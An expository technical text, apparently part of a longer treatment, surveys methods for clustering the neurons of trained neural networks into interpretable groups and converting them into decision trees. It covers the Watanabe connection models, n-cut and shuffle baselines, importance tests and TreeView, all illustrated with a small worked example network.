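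### What the 2018 version changed

The 2017 version counts a connection wherever the absolute value of a weight is at least ξ, so it can't distinguish ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1), which is on when both inputs are on, from ReLU(x1 − x2), which is on when only x1 is. The 2018 version records different connections from x2 to these two neurons.

In 2017, Watanabe and colleagues also gave the probabilities a different meaning. Following Newman and Leicht, they defined τ(c, i) as the share of group c's incoming connections that come from neuron i, so each group's values add up to 1. The likelihood includes only connections that exist. From the same starting guess, group A's shares in the example are 0.375, 0.375 and 0.25, and one round raises the membership of h1 and h2 to 0.63, compared with 0.77 in the 2018 version. The 2018 version raises it more partly because it also counts the missing connection from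 x3 as evidence.

Shares are undefined for a group with no connections on one side, and in their 2017 experiments Watanabe and colleagues removed neurons that had no connections. The remedy, from Wang and Lai's *Detecting groups of similar components in complex networks* (2008), is to give every possible link its own probability between 0 and 1. In one of the paper's tests, 7 members of a 70-member network all linked to each other and the remaining links were random. An algorithm that ignored missing links put all 70 members in one group. Giving the missing links even a small weight reduced the error abruptly.

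### What a soft membership means

A membership between 0 and 1 means that a neuron's group is uncertain, which a merge tree can't show. Newman and Leicht give two examples from their version of the model. In a friendship network of 34 karate club members, the algorithm assigned each of 21 members entirely to one of two groups, and some of the uncertain members were on the border between the groups. In an artificial network, eight members belonged to none of the four groups, and the algorithm gave each of them a membership of about 0.25 in every group.

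The model assumes that each neuron belongs to exactly one group, so a membership of 0.5 in each of two groups means that the neuron is equally likely to belong to either, not that it does two jobs.

The model also tends to overstate its certainty when a layer has many connections. Suppose a neuron has 100 connections and each is only 1.1 times as probable under group A as under group B. The ratios multiply to about 14,000, so with groups of equal size the membership in A exceeds 0.999. If many of those connections go to neighbouring pixels that carry nearly the same information, the real evidence is much weaker. Watanabe and colleagues keep only the most likely group for each neuron, so their final pictures don't show which neurons fit more than one group almost equally well.

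### What the experiments found

The most convincing tests use artificial data for which the right answer is known. In 2017, Watanabe and colleagues generated data from three independent networks, each with 15 inputs, 15 hidden neurons and 15 outputs. They merged the data, trained one network with 45 neurons in every layer, and recovered the three parts. They then added bundles of connections between the three original networks. The method separated the layers almost correctly with up to seven extra bundles, but not with eight or more. In 2018, they also recovered three independent parts from a network with two hidden layers.

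The other experiments have no known answer. In the 2017 paper, Watanabe and colleagues used statistics on 1,905 Japanese municipalities to train a network to predict 18 figures from 24 others, such as population and number of businesses. One group of inputs, containing the working-age population, the number of general households and the number of executives, connected through its own hidden groups to a few outputs, all counts of particular types of household. They trained the network 300 times and interpreted the groups from the most accurate run, so it is unclear whether the other 299 would have given the same groups.

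The 2018 paper again used the prices of taro, radish and carrot. In the first hidden layer, one group used the previous month's prices of all three vegetables, and another also used prices from one and two years earlier. These descriptions are based on new measures of how strongly the inputs affect a group and how strongly the group affects the outputs.

The last experiment used 20-by-20-pixel drawings of ten shapes, including hearts, arrows and faces. Pixels around the edge formed a group that the network hardly used, while a group at the centre mattered most for crosses, ribbons and faces. But several groups in the same layer used similar inputs or contributed to similar outputs, and Watanabe and colleagues found it hard to say what each one did. They suggested measuring every neuron's role first and then grouping neurons with similar roles. Watanabe later did this with correlation vectors.

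### The threshold and the size of the weights

The threshold ξ varied widely between these experiments:

| Year | Data | Threshold ξ | Groups per layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Three artificial networks | 0.3 | 3 |
| 2017 | Municipalities | 0.5 | 5 |
| 2018 | Three artificial networks | 0.3 | 3 |
| 2018 | Drawings | 0.005 | 10 |
| 2018 | Vegetable prices | 0.0005 | 3 |

In the example, a poorly chosen threshold of 1.5 removes all the connections of h1 and h3, because none of their weights exceeds 1. Their records are then identical, so the algorithm gives them identical memberships and puts them in the same group, although one responds to x1 and x2 and the other to x3.

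Some direct evidence of this sensitivity comes from 2017, when Watanabe and colleagues tested whether networks with more clearly separated groups made smaller errors on new data. In the setting that pushed weights most strongly towards zero, the correlation between separation and error was −0.43 with a threshold of 0.3, but 0.04 with a threshold of 0.6. In the two weaker settings, it was between −0.44 and −0.61 at both thresholds.

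The 2017 method has another threshold, which decides when to draw a single line between two groups to represent all the connections between their members. The 2018 paper reports that the resulting picture changes greatly with this threshold. That paper's measures of a group's effect make the lines unnecessary, but the algorithm still needs ξ to find the groups.

Even a well-chosen threshold discards the size of the weights. At a threshold of 0.5, a neuron with weights 5 and 0.6 from two inputs has the same record as one with weights 0.6 and 5, though the two neurons respond mainly to different inputs. At 0.0005, a weight of 0.001 counts as much as a weight of 5.

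Aicher, Jacobs and Clauset avoid this loss in *Adapting the Stochastic Block Model to Edge-Weighted Networks* (2013) by modelling the weights directly. A stochastic block model is a related model in which the probability of a link between two members depends only on their groups. In their version, the groups also determine the distribution of the link's weight. This version did better in numerical tests than applying a threshold first. *Learning Latent Block Structure in Weighted Networks* (2014) describes a case in which no threshold recovers the right groups. Neither paper is about trained neural networks. Watanabe and colleagues' 2017 paper mentions using weight sizes as a possible improvement, but the 2018 version still applies a threshold.

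Using weight sizes would bring back the problem of scale, because the model would place h2 far from h1 after the tenfold rescaling described earlier. Rescaling can also change the result of thresholding. At a threshold of 0.5, h2 would lose its connection to the output, because that connection's weight has fallen to 0.1. The difficulty is greater for ReLU networks than for the networks Watanabe and colleagues used, whose S-shaped neurons can't be rescaled exactly in this way.

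### Sparse training

All the networks in both papers had special training that pushes unneeded weights towards zero. Instead of minimising only the error, the training minimises

(n / 2) × (mean squared error) + λ × (sum of the absolute values of all weights),

where n is the number of training examples and λ sets the strength of the second term, called an L1 penalty. A weight that does little to reduce the error costs more than it contributes, so it shrinks until it is near zero. A threshold can then separate the remaining weights from the rest.

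Networks trained without such a penalty usually have many weights of intermediate size, with no obvious threshold for separating large from small. Neither paper tests the method on such a network. Someone who wants to explain an existing one can apply a threshold anyway and risk arbitrary groups, or train a sparse network for the same task and explain that. However, the sparse network may reach the same answers in a different way from the original.

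### Different starts, different groups

The EM algorithm improves its starting guess step by step, so it can stop at a local optimum, where no small change improves the solution but a better one exists elsewhere. It also makes no progress if every membership in the example starts at 0.5, because both groups then have the same connection probabilities and the memberships never change. Newman and Leicht therefore start with small random differences between the memberships, run the algorithm several times where necessary, and keep the result with the highest likelihood.

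Watanabe and colleagues did the same with 10 runs per layer in 2017 and 300 in 2018. In between, they published *Recursive Extraction of Modular Structure from Layered Neural Networks* (2017), where they describe the earlier method's convergence as "not sufficiently stable" and dependent on the initial parameters. They propose repeating a cycle of training, grouping and removing unnecessary connections. For the grouping, they use variational Bayes, which approximates a probability distribution over a model's unknowns instead of choosing one best value for each.

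More runs increase the chance of finding the best-scoring solution, but several solutions may deserve attention. For example, if three hidden neurons, each connected to a different input, must be split into two groups, any two of them can share a group. All three arrangements fit equally well, so which one appears is random.

In a less obvious case, Wang and Lai found two local optima for the karate club network. One separated the two factions into which the club later split, and the other separated the well-connected leaders from everyone else. Which one scored higher depended on how far the model allowed groups to differ in their average number of links. The model could likewise group a layer's neurons by how many connections they have instead of by what they connect to.

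Wang and Lai recommend examining other high-scoring solutions as well as the best one. In a network of 62 dolphins, their two best solutions grouped all but one animal the same way, which is a good sign that the rest of the grouping is reliable. The same comparison would show which neurons in a layer stay in the same group across solutions.

The user has to set the number of groups before the algorithm starts, and repeated runs don't help with choosing it. Watanabe later wrote that the results of these earlier methods could change greatly with that number and that there was no criterion for choosing it. This was one reason for switching to a merge tree.

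### A probability distribution over each weight

In the model above, the weights are fixed and the probabilities describe how connections vary within a group. A Bayesian neural network attaches probabilities to the weights themselves. It starts with a prior, a distribution over possible weights before training, and combines it with the data to get a posterior:

p(weights | data) ∝ p(data | weights) × p(weights).

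The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". A weight's posterior is narrow when the data and the prior leave little doubt about its value, and wide when quite different values are also plausible.

Connection probabilities could add a measure of confidence to an explanation. Suppose the posterior for the weight from x1 to h1 is a bell curve with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.5. The probability that the weight exceeds the threshold of 0.5 is 0.84. For h2, with mean 2 and the same standard deviation, it is above 0.99. These probabilities could replace the corresponding entries in A⁺, and the update formulas would work unchanged. Watanabe and colleagues already enter 0.99 and 0.01 instead of 1 and 0 to keep the computation stable.

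One obstacle is that the labels of hidden neurons are arbitrary. Swapping all the weights of h1 and h3 leaves the network's outputs unchanged, so h1 in one sample from the posterior may have the same function as h3 in another. Averaging over such samples would obscure the groups unless the neurons were first matched across samples.

A limited search found no work that uses a posterior over a trained network's weights to form groups. *Recursive Extraction* uses variational Bayes, but to find the groups rather than to estimate a posterior over the weights. The closest work found is from neuroscience. *Bayesian latent structure discovery from multi-neuron recordings* (2016) infers connections between living neurons from recordings of their activity. In one version of its model, each neuron has a hidden type, and the types of two neurons affect how likely they are to connect and how strongly.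 Those connections are uncertain because they can't be read directly from the recordings, whereas a trained network's weights are known exactly.

### A prior that pulls weights together

Soft weight sharing is a way of training a network so that its weights gather around a few common values. Its prior for each weight w is a mixture of bell curves,

p(w) = Σₘ αₘ N(w; μₘ, σₘ²),

where N is a normal distribution with mean μₘ and standard deviation σₘ, and αₘ is the proportion of weights that belong to curve m. Training adds −ln p(w) to the error for every weight, which pulls each weight towards a nearby mean. The means can themselves shift during training.

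The result is a shorter description of the network. In the example, the 12 weights between the inputs and hidden neurons take only three values: six are 0, three are 1 and three are 2. A curve centred on 0 would also help separate absent connections from real ones, much as an L1 penalty does.

However, this prior groups weights, and weights of equal size need not belong to neurons with similar roles. In the example, it wrongly groups h1's non-zero weights with h3's, because all are 1, and h2's with h4's, because all are 2.

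The shared values could group neurons only if they depended on which neurons each weight connects. *A shotgun sampling solution for the common input problem* (2013) uses a prior of this kind for biological circuits. It assumes that each non-zero weight comes from a bell curve whose mean depends only on the types of the two neurons involved. It also sorts neurons into excitatory ones, which raise the activity of the neurons they connect to, and inhibitory ones, which lower it. To do this, it estimates all the weights, classifies each neuron by whether most of its outgoing weights are positive or negative, and then estimates the weights again so that their signs fit the classification. The search found no comparable use of soft weight sharing to group the neurons of a trained artificial network.

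## Checking that a group has a role of its own

A clustering algorithm will divide any network into groups, even one with random weights, so finding groups is no evidence that they mean anything. To check, one can compare the grouping with what chance would produce, or disable a group and see what the network can no longer do.

### The normalised cut

*Clusterability in Neural Networks* applies the comparison with chance to groups of neurons defined by their connections. The researchers turn the network into a graph, leaving out the biases. Each neuron, including the inputs and outputs, is a point, and a line joins two neurons in adjacent layers if a weight connects them. The line's strength is the absolute value of that weight.

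The degree of a neuron is the total strength of its lines, and the volume of a group, vol(X), is the sum of its members' degrees. If W(X) is the total strength of the lines that lead out of group X, the normalised cut, or n-cut, of a division into k groups is

n-cut(X₁, …, X_k) = W(X₁)/vol(X₁) + … + W(X_k)/vol(X_k).

A low n-cut means most of the connection strength stays inside the groups. Without the division by volume, the smallest cut would often just split off one weakly connected neuron. Dividing by volume makes such a single-neuron group add 1 to the n-cut, the most any group can add, because all of its connections lead outside it.

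Suppose the example network is split into two groups, one containing x1, x2, h1 and h2 and the other containing x3, h3, h4 and the score. The only lines between the groups run from h1 and h2 to the score, and each has strength 1. The groups' volumes are 14 and 12, so the n-cut is 2/14 + 2/12 = 0.31, the lowest possible with two groups. Putting x1, x3, h1 and h3 in one group and the rest in the other gives an n-cut of 1.10.

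If we pick a group at random and then pick one of its members' lines, with probability proportional to the line's strength, the chance that the line leads out of the group is the n-cut divided by the number of groups. In the example, this chance is about 0.15.

A large network has too many possible divisions to try them all, so the researchers use spectral clustering to find a good one. The algorithm computes the k eigenvectors with the smallest eigenvalues of the matrix D⁻¹(D − A), where A contains the line strengths and D has the neurons' degrees on its diagonal. An eigenvector is a vector that the matrix only scales, and its eigenvalue is the scaling factor. Each eigenvector contains one number per neuron, and strongly connected neurons tend to have similar numbers. K-means then groups neurons whose k numbers are similar.

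For two groups in the example, the first eigenvector gives every neuron the same number, so only the second matters. Scaled so that x3 gets 1, its values are:

| x1 | x2 | h1 | h2 | Score | h3 | h4 | x3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.62 | −0.62 | −0.43 | −0.56 | 0.18 | 0.72 | 0.88 | 1 |

Splitting them by sign gives the division with the lowest n-cut.

The user still has to choose k, the number of groups. *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation* (2025), a study of training that encourages separate groups, sets k using the largest gap between neighbouring eigenvalues. *Clusterability in Neural Networks* uses 12 groups in its main experiments.

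### Trained networks against shuffled ones

An untrained network isn't a sufficient baseline on its own, because training changes how the sizes of the weights are distributed, and an uneven distribution can lower the n-cut by itself. The researchers therefore also shuffle the trained weights within each layer, which keeps their values but destroys their arrangement. In the example, swapping h2's weights from x2 and x3 raises the lowest possible n-cut from 0.31 to 0.59.

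They tested fully connected networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons each, and several convolutional networks, which slide small filters over an image. In these, they counted each channel, the set of outputs from one filter, as a neuron. Some networks had dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, or pruning, which removed 90 per cent of the weights. Others had an L1 penalty on the absolute values of the weights or an L2 penalty on their squares. The table shows some of the results. VGG and ResNet are families of larger convolutional networks, and CIFAR-10 and ImageNet are collections of photographs.

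| Network and data | Training | N-cut | Average n-cut after shuffling | Networks below all their shuffles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | Standard | 10.02 | 10.17 | 5 of 5 |
| Fully connected, MNIST | Dropout, pruning | 8.35 | 9.25 | 5 of 5 |
| Fully connected, MNIST | L1 penalty, pruning | 10.06 | 2.72 | 0 of 5 |
| Small convolutional, MNIST | Pruning | 10.46 | 10.03 | 0 of 5 |
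| VGG, CIFAR-10 | Dropout, L2 penalty | 8.36 | 8.25 | 1 of 5 |
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | Dropout, pruning | 6.34 | 7.98 | 5 of 5 |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | Ready-trained | 7.80 | 8.21 | 1 of 1 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | Ready-trained | 4.13 | 4.19 | 1 of 1 |

The fully connected networks had n-cuts between 10.2 and 10.4 before training, so most of them became more clusterable during training. All six ImageNet networks were also more clusterable than at least 99 of their 100 shuffled versions. But the differences are modest. In the fully connected network with dropout and pruning, a line from a randomly chosen group leads outside it 70 per cent of the time, compared with 77 per cent after shuffling, so the groups are far from separate.

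There are also many exceptions. None of the pruned small convolutional networks beat all their shuffles, and only one of 25 unpruned VGG networks did. The result also depended on the number of groups. In a further test on 40 pruned, fully connected networks, at least 37 beat all 320 shuffles when divided into 4, 7 or 10 groups, but none did with 2.

The L1 result matters for the connection probabilities in the previous section because Watanabe and colleagues' method relies on L1 training. The shuffled n-cut of 2.72 is probably misleading. When most weights are close to zero, shuffling can leave a few neurons almost cut off from the rest, which makes the n-cut very low. But the trained network's n-cut of 10.06 is hardly better than an untrained network's, so an L1 penalty doesn't guarantee well-separated groups.

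Further experiments tested possible causes of clusterability. In one, the network received two digits side by side and had to output the last digit of their sum, so it could process each half separately before combining them. After pruning, the n-cut was 8.46, compared with 9.18 for the shuffles. When both halves showed the same digit and the network only had to identify it, the gap was much smaller, 8.92 against 9.04. This difference would be expected if separate groups handled separate parts of the task.

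But networks also became clusterable when they memorised 3,000 images of random pixels with random labels. All ten networks trained this way without dropout had lower n-cuts than their shuffled versions, with an average of 8.75 against 9.15. Such data contain no meaningful sub-tasks, so a low n-cut can't show that a group has a role a person would recognise.

The n-cut also depends on the scale of the neurons. The tenfold rescaling of h2 described earlier leaves every score unchanged but lowers the n-cut of the division above from 0.31 to 0.11. When the researchers trained networks to have a low n-cut, they dealt with this by rescaling each hidden neuron's incoming weights and bias to a common overall size.

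Another score, called modularity, includes the comparison with chance in its formula. *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* (2025) gives it as

Q = (1/2m) × Σ (A(i, j) − d(i)d(j)/2m),

where A(i, j) is the strength of the line between neurons i and j, d(i) is the degree of neuron i, m is the total strength of all lines, and the sum runs over pairs in the same group. The subtracted term is the strength one would expect if lines formed at random between neurons with these degrees. The division of the example network above has a Q of 0.34, while a single group containing everything has a Q of 0. The formula fits layered networks imperfectly, because it expects some connection between neurons in the same layer, where none can exist.

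### Connected neurons and similar neurons

Neurons that behave alike needn't be connected to each other. For example, no weight joins h1 and h2. They are in the same group only because both have strong connections to x1 and x2. The score correlates more strongly with h1 (0.79) than with h3 (0.61), yet the grouping with the lowest n-cut puts it with h3.

We therefore can't use a low n-cut to validate groups found from activations, or a high one to refute them. *Emergence of Functionally Differentiated Structures via Mutual Information Minimization* (2025) measures functional modularity from the correlations between neurons' activity, and measures structural modularity separately. The comparable test for groups of similar neurons is whether their members are more alike than expected by chance, though this wouldn't show what the groups contribute to the network's answer.

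### Replacing activity with its average

Watanabe and colleagues proposed two measures of a group's role in 2018. To find how much input i affects group c, they replace that input with its average over the training data and record how far the group's activations move:

effect of input i on group c = √[(1/n) Σ (a − a′)²],

where a and a′ are a neuron's activation before and after the replacement, n is the number of examples, and the sum runs over all examples and all neurons in the group. To find how much the group affects an output, they replace the activation of every neuron in the group with that neuron's average:

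effect of group c on output j = √[(1/n) Σ (y − y′)²],

where y and y′ are the output before and after, and the sum runs over the examples.

In the example, h1 and h2 together contribute 3 to the score on two inputs and 0 on the other six, so their average contribution is 0.75. Replacing them with their averages changes the score by 2.25 on two inputs and by 0.75 on six. The effect is √[(2 × 2.25² + 6 × 0.75²)/8] = 1.30. The other group contributes either 0 or 2, with an average of 1, so its effect is 1.00. All the effects are:

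| Group | x1 on group | x2 on group | x3 on group | Group on score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {h1, h2} | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0 | 1.30 |
| {h3, h4} | 0 | 0 | 0.87 | 1.00 |

These measures come from interventions, unlike the correlations that Watanabe used later, so a neuron with an output weight of zero has no effect on the score.

However, the measures don't show how a group uses its inputs. In the experiment with drawings, the central group of pixels mattered for crosses and ribbons, which have an X there, and for faces, which are blank there. Watanabe and colleagues couldn't tell whether the network was responding to the X, the blank space or both. They also note that the measures don't explain how the next group processes one group's information.

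The effect on a group has two further problems. It adds up the changes in all members, so it tends to be larger for large groups. It also depends on the scale of the neurons' activations. Making h2 ten times larger raises the effect of x1 on {h1, h2} from 0.79 to 7.08, although the effect on the score stays at 1.30. The problem of scale was limited in Watanabe and colleagues' networks, because their neurons' activations always lay between 0 and 1.

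An average can also put the network in a state that no real input produces, such as x3 at 0.5, where h3 and h4 are no longer copies. The choice of replacement can change which group looks more important. Replacing {h1, h2} with zeros changes the class of only one input, while replacing {h3, h4} with zeros changes three. By this test {h3, h4} matters more, but ranking the groups by their effect on the score gives the opposite order.

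### Comparing groups with random sets of neurons

An effect of 1.30 means little unless we can compare it with the effects of other sets of neurons. The example has six possible pairs of hidden neurons. Setting {h1, h2} to zero lowers the network's accuracy by 12.5 percentage points, and setting {h3, h4} to zero lowers it by 37.5. The other four pairs take one neuron from each group, and setting any of them to zero does not lower accuracy, because a copy of each removed neuron remains.

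Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, turned this comparison into a statistical test. They call a network locally specialised if parts of it perform understandable sub-tasks. A computer can't easily judge what is understandable, so they measure importance and coherence instead. A group is important if the network performs worse without it, and coherent if its neurons respond to related features.

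They formed groups by spectral clustering, using either the weights or the squared correlations between activations, and split any group that spanned several layers. As a control, they drew 19 random sets of the same size from the same layer for each group. *No Clustering, No Routing* (2025) uses a similar control for transformers, with 100 random sets per group.

Hod and colleagues measured a group's importance by setting all weights into and out of it to zero and recording the drop in accuracy. Their most informative measure of coherence was a visualisation score. An algorithm adjusts an image to activate the whole group as strongly as possible, and the score is the group's total activation. If one image can strongly activate all the neurons, they probably respond to related things.

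They then summarised the results for each network in two ways:

- The Fisher statistic is the average of −ln p, where p is a group's rank among its random sets, expressed as a fraction between 0 and 1. A low p means that the group beats most of them. Chance gives an average of 0.98, and a higher figure means that unusually many groups stand out.
- The effect measure is the average of 2x/(x + μ), where x is the group's result and μ is the average result of its random sets. It is above 1 if the typical group does better than a random set, and 1.05 means about 10 per cent better.

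The table shows groups found from weights across the whole network and groups found from activations within each layer.

| Network and data | Groups from | Importance: Fisher | Importance: effect | Visualisation: Fisher | Visualisation: effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | Weights | 2.13 | 1.12 | 1.32 | 1.00 |
| Fully connected, MNIST | Activations | 1.69 | 0.93 | 1.36 | 1.03 |
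| Small convolutional, MNIST | Weights | 1.29 | 0.84 | 1.10 | 1.00 |
| Small convolutional, MNIST | Activations | 1.46 | 0.94 | 1.05 | 0.93 |
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | Weights | 1.50 | 0.68 | 1.46 | 0.87 |
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | Activations | 1.56 | 0.96 | 2.67 | 1.38 |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | Weights | 2.54 | 1.21 | 1.72 | 1.04 |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | Activations | 1.66 | 1.06 | 1.85 | 1.06 |

All the Fisher statistics in the table are significantly above chance except the two visualisation results for the small convolutional network. But several of the effect measures for importance are below 1. In the VGG network for CIFAR-10, unusually many of the groups found from weights are important, yet the typical group matters less than a random set of neurons. The clustering finds some important groups along with many that have no special importance. Filan (2024), in *Structure and Representation in Neural Networks*,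 also concludes that clustering finds important and coherent groups, but that not every group it finds is important and coherent.

This is a reason to test groups individually in the three-step method. A good overall score for a network doesn't justify using every group as a question in the decision tree.

The groups were rarely specific to a class. Hod and colleagues measured whether removing a group hurt some classes more than others. In most networks, the differences between classes were no larger than when random sets of neurons were removed, and often smaller. This needn't be a problem for a decision tree, which can combine several features shared between classes, but it does mean one shouldn't expect a "cat group" or a "dog group".

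Duplicate neurons could explain some of the positive results, as they do in the example. A clustering algorithm tends to put copies together, so removing the group removes every copy, while removing a random set usually leaves some behind. Dropout and L2 penalties both encourage duplication, so Hod and colleagues tested this explanation by training VGG networks without either. For groups found from activations within each layer, the Fisher statistic for importance rose from 1.56 to 1.76 and the effect measure from 0.96 to 1.05, so duplication can't be the whole explanation for the importance results. The published coherence figures for these networks are identical to the importance figures, apparently through a copying error, so they can't be used to tell whether the same is true of coherence.

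Grouping neurons that are copies of one another is still useful for a decision tree, but such a group is a weaker discovery than a group of different neurons that work together on a sub-task. These tests can't distinguish the two kinds of group or identify the sub-task. Hod and colleagues recommend using the tests to find groups that deserve closer study.

### How well such groupings have worked

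In their 2022 survey, Räuker and colleagues conclude that methods for dividing a trained network into groups have had "very limited success in finding highly-composite partitionings", presumably meaning divisions of a whole network into many distinct parts. Their judgement covers groups found from weights and from activations, and it includes Watanabe's work. Stephen Casper is an author of the survey and of both clustering studies described above, so one of the critics helped develop the methods.

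The judgement is compatible with the positive results, because finding a few important groups is much easier than dividing a whole network so that every group has its own role. A complete explanation requires such a division. The survey suggests combining these methods with training that encourages separate groups.

More recent work mostly supports this view. In the language-model studies described earlier, Xu found groups of attention heads that mattered in two models but not in a third, and Shilov and colleagues' groups accounted for about a tenth of predictions.

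*Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (Saha, Bergen and Khosla, 2026) uses a stricter test from neuroscience called double dissociation. Removing one group must harm one function and spare another, and removing a second group must do the reverse. The example network passes because without {h1, h2} it no longer responds to "x1 and x2" but still responds to x3, and without {h3, h4} the opposite happens.

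Saha and colleagues trained recurrent networks, which feed their activations back into themselves, on 11 simple cognitive tasks. They looked for separate neurons behind two tasks that have no computation in common. One task was to respond in the direction opposite to a stimulus, and the other was to report which of two stimuli was stronger. Their score is higher when the neurons behind the two tasks separate more cleanly.

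The result depended on the neurons' activation function. With softplus, a smooth version of ReLU, groups of neurons scored 0.59. With tanh, an S-shaped function, they scored 0.00, because removing either group damaged performance on the other task too much. Searching for a better assignment of neurons to tasks raised the tanh score only to 0.08, even though the search, unlike ordinary clustering, used the tasks to choose the neurons.

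The tanh network did have separable parts when Saha and colleagues let each part consist of weighted combinations of neurons rather than individual neurons, and the score rose to as much as 0.47. They found a similar pattern in Swin-Base, an image model, when they tried to separate a picture's content from its artistic style. They looked up each picture's nearest neighbours in each part of the model and counted how many had the same style. Lookups in the part assigned to style gave only 1.1 times as many same-style neighbours as lookups in the part assigned to content when the parts were sets of neurons, but 16 times as many when they were weighted combinations. These lookups show what information each part contains, but not whether the model needs it. Saha and colleagues tested that by removing parts, but only in the recurrent networks.

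These findings strengthen the survey's conclusion for groups of neurons, but suggest that the failure may come from using neurons as the unit. The softplus result is more encouraging for the three-step method because softplus is close to ReLU. However, it comes from a pair of tasks that should be especially easy to separate.

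## Turning the groups into a decision tree

To explain a particular answer, we need to know, besides the groups themselves, what state each group is in when the network receives the input and which questions about those states lead to the answer. TreeView, by Thiagarajan and colleagues, builds a decision tree from this information. Other methods build trees from single neurons, weighted sums of neurons or the raw input, and a few convert the whole network into a tree with no loss.

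### Merge trees and decision trees

The merge tree from Ward's method can't serve as the decision tree, because it sorts neurons rather than inputs. Each fork in a decision tree needs a question with exactly one answer for each input. In the example network, the last merge joins {h1, h2} with {h3, h4}, so the top fork of the merge tree has one group on each side. The input 1, 1, 1 activates both groups and would have to follow both branches, while 0, 0, 0 activates neither group and would have no branch to follow.

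A merge tree can become a decision tree if it groups the classes instead of the hidden neurons, because the network gives each input exactly one class. AIhub's *Making decision trees accurate again* describes neural-backed decision trees, which work this way. Each class has one output neuron, whose weights form a vector. Hierarchical clustering merges classes with similar vectors, and each branch gets the average vector of the classes below it. At each split, an input follows the branch whose vector has the larger dot product with the activations of the last hidden layer.

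Suppose the weight vectors are (3, 1, 0) for cat, (1, 3, 0) for dog and (0, 0, 5) for car, with no biases. For the activations (2, 0, 1), the network's scores are 6, 2 and 5, so it predicts "cat". The merge tree joins cat and dog, whose average is (2, 2, 0). At the first fork, this pair scores 4 and car scores 5, so the tree predicts "car". Neural-backed trees reduce such disagreements by training the network further so that inputs take the right branch at each fork. The tree then describes the retrained network, not the original. Its forks are based only on the output layer's weights, so it contains no groups of hidden neurons.

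### How TreeView works

Thiagarajan and colleagues start with a trained, fully connected network and a table of its activations on the training inputs. They then proceed as follows:

1. Cluster the neurons of a hidden layer into K groups whose members have similar activations across the training inputs.
2. Take one group at a time and cluster the inputs into L sets, using only that group's activations. Inputs in the same set put the group in roughly the same state, and the number of the set is the group's label for those inputs.
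3. Collect the K labels of each input into its meta-feature.
4. For each group, train a random forest to predict the label from the raw input. A random forest is a collection of decision trees, each grown from a random sample of the data, that vote on the answer.
5. Fit a single decision tree, the surrogate tree, that predicts the class from the meta-feature.

The second step also handles groups whose members respond in opposite ways, such as h3 and the extra neuron h5 = ReLU(1 − x3). Clustering the inputs gives this group two clear states, one with activations (1, 0) and one with (0, 1). Clustering doesn't remove the problem of scale, since a neuron with very large activations can determine the states of its whole group.

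The labels are names, so their numerical order has no meaning. If a group has states 1, 2 and 3, many tree-fitting programs will treat those numbers as measurements and form questions such as "is the label at most 2?", which puts two unrelated states together. Giving each state its own yes-or-no entry avoids this.

### The tree for the example network

Over the eight inputs, the activations of {h1, h2} are either (0, 0) or (1, 2), and those of {h3, h4} are either (0, 0) or (1, 1). Each group therefore has two states, silent and active, and the eight inputs share four meta-features:

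| {h1, h2} | {h3, h4} | Inputs | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent | Silent | 000, 010, 100 | 0 |
| Silent | Active | 001, 011, 101 | 1 |
| Active | Silent | 110 | 1 |
| Active | Active | 111 | 1 |

A common way to choose the first question is to use the Gini index, which is 1 minus the sum of the squared class shares. It is 0 for a set that contains only one class. Five of the eight inputs belong to class 1 and three to class 0, so the index starts at 1 − (5/8)² − (3/8)² = 0.47.

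If the first question is whether {h3, h4} is active, the four "yes" inputs all belong to class 1 and have an index of 0. One of the four "no" inputs also belongs to class 1, so their index is 0.375. The average over all eight inputs is 0.19. Starting with {h1, h2} gives an average of 0.375, so the algorithm starts with {h3, h4}.

If {h3, h4} is active, the tree outputs class 1. If it is silent, the tree outputs class 1 when {h1, h2} is active and class 0 otherwise. The tree has three leaves and matches the network on all eight inputs. The random forests are unnecessary here, because {h3, h4} is active exactly when x3 is on, and {h1, h2} is active exactly when x1 and x2 are both on. Substituting those conditions into the tree gives back the rule "(x1 and x2) or x3".

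The match depends on the inputs being 0 or 1. The input 0, 0, 0.6 gives h3 = 0.6 and h4 = 0.2, so the score is 0.3 and the network predicts class 1. But the activations (0.6, 0.2) are closer to (0, 0) than to (1, 1), so {h3, h4} gets the label "silent" and the tree predicts class 0. Replacing a group's activations with a label discards how active the group is, so the tree gives the wrong answer for some inputs near the boundary between two states.

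### The demonstration

Thiagarajan and colleagues demonstrated TreeView on 2,310 patches cut from outdoor images. Each patch measures three by three pixels, has 19 numerical attributes, and belongs to one of seven classes, such as grass, sky or cement. The network had hidden layers of 128, 64 and 64 neurons.

They display an explanation as a grid, with a column for each class and a row for each group on the input's path through the tree. A group rules out a class if its activations clearly separate that class from the true one. In one correctly classified example, the first group ruled out grass, path, sky and window, but ruling out cement took three more groups. In a misclassified example, the true class was window, and none of the groups clearly separated it from foliage. The grid shows which two classes the network confused and how far it got in ruling out the others, which is more specific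 than a heat map. However, the user has to know the true class to draw the grid.

The only measurements are two accuracies, 96 and 94 per cent, presumably for the network and the surrogate in that order. Thiagarajan and colleagues conclude that the surrogate doesn't sacrifice accuracy for simplicity. They don't report fidelity, and it can't be calculated from the two accuracies. If both come from the same test set, the network is wrong on 4 per cent of it and the surrogate on 6 per cent. If they never err on the same patch, they disagree on 10 per cent of patches and the fidelity is 90 per cent. If the surrogate repeats all of the network's errors, the fidelity is 98 per cent. At 90 per cent, the surrogate would reproduce none of the network's mistakes, which someone might want explained.

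The paper also leaves out the number of groups, the number of states and the size of the tree, so we can't judge from the demonstration how easy the tree is to read.

### The forests between the tree and the input

When TreeView explains a new input, the random forests supply the labels, so the network's activations aren't needed. TreeView also displays a ranking of the original attributes by how much each forest relies on them, which links each group to those attributes.

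A short path through the decision tree depends on a large amount of hidden computation. If a path contains four questions and each forest has 100 trees, the four answers come from the votes of 400 trees. A ranking shows that an attribute matters to a forest, but not the rule that connects the attribute to the group's state.

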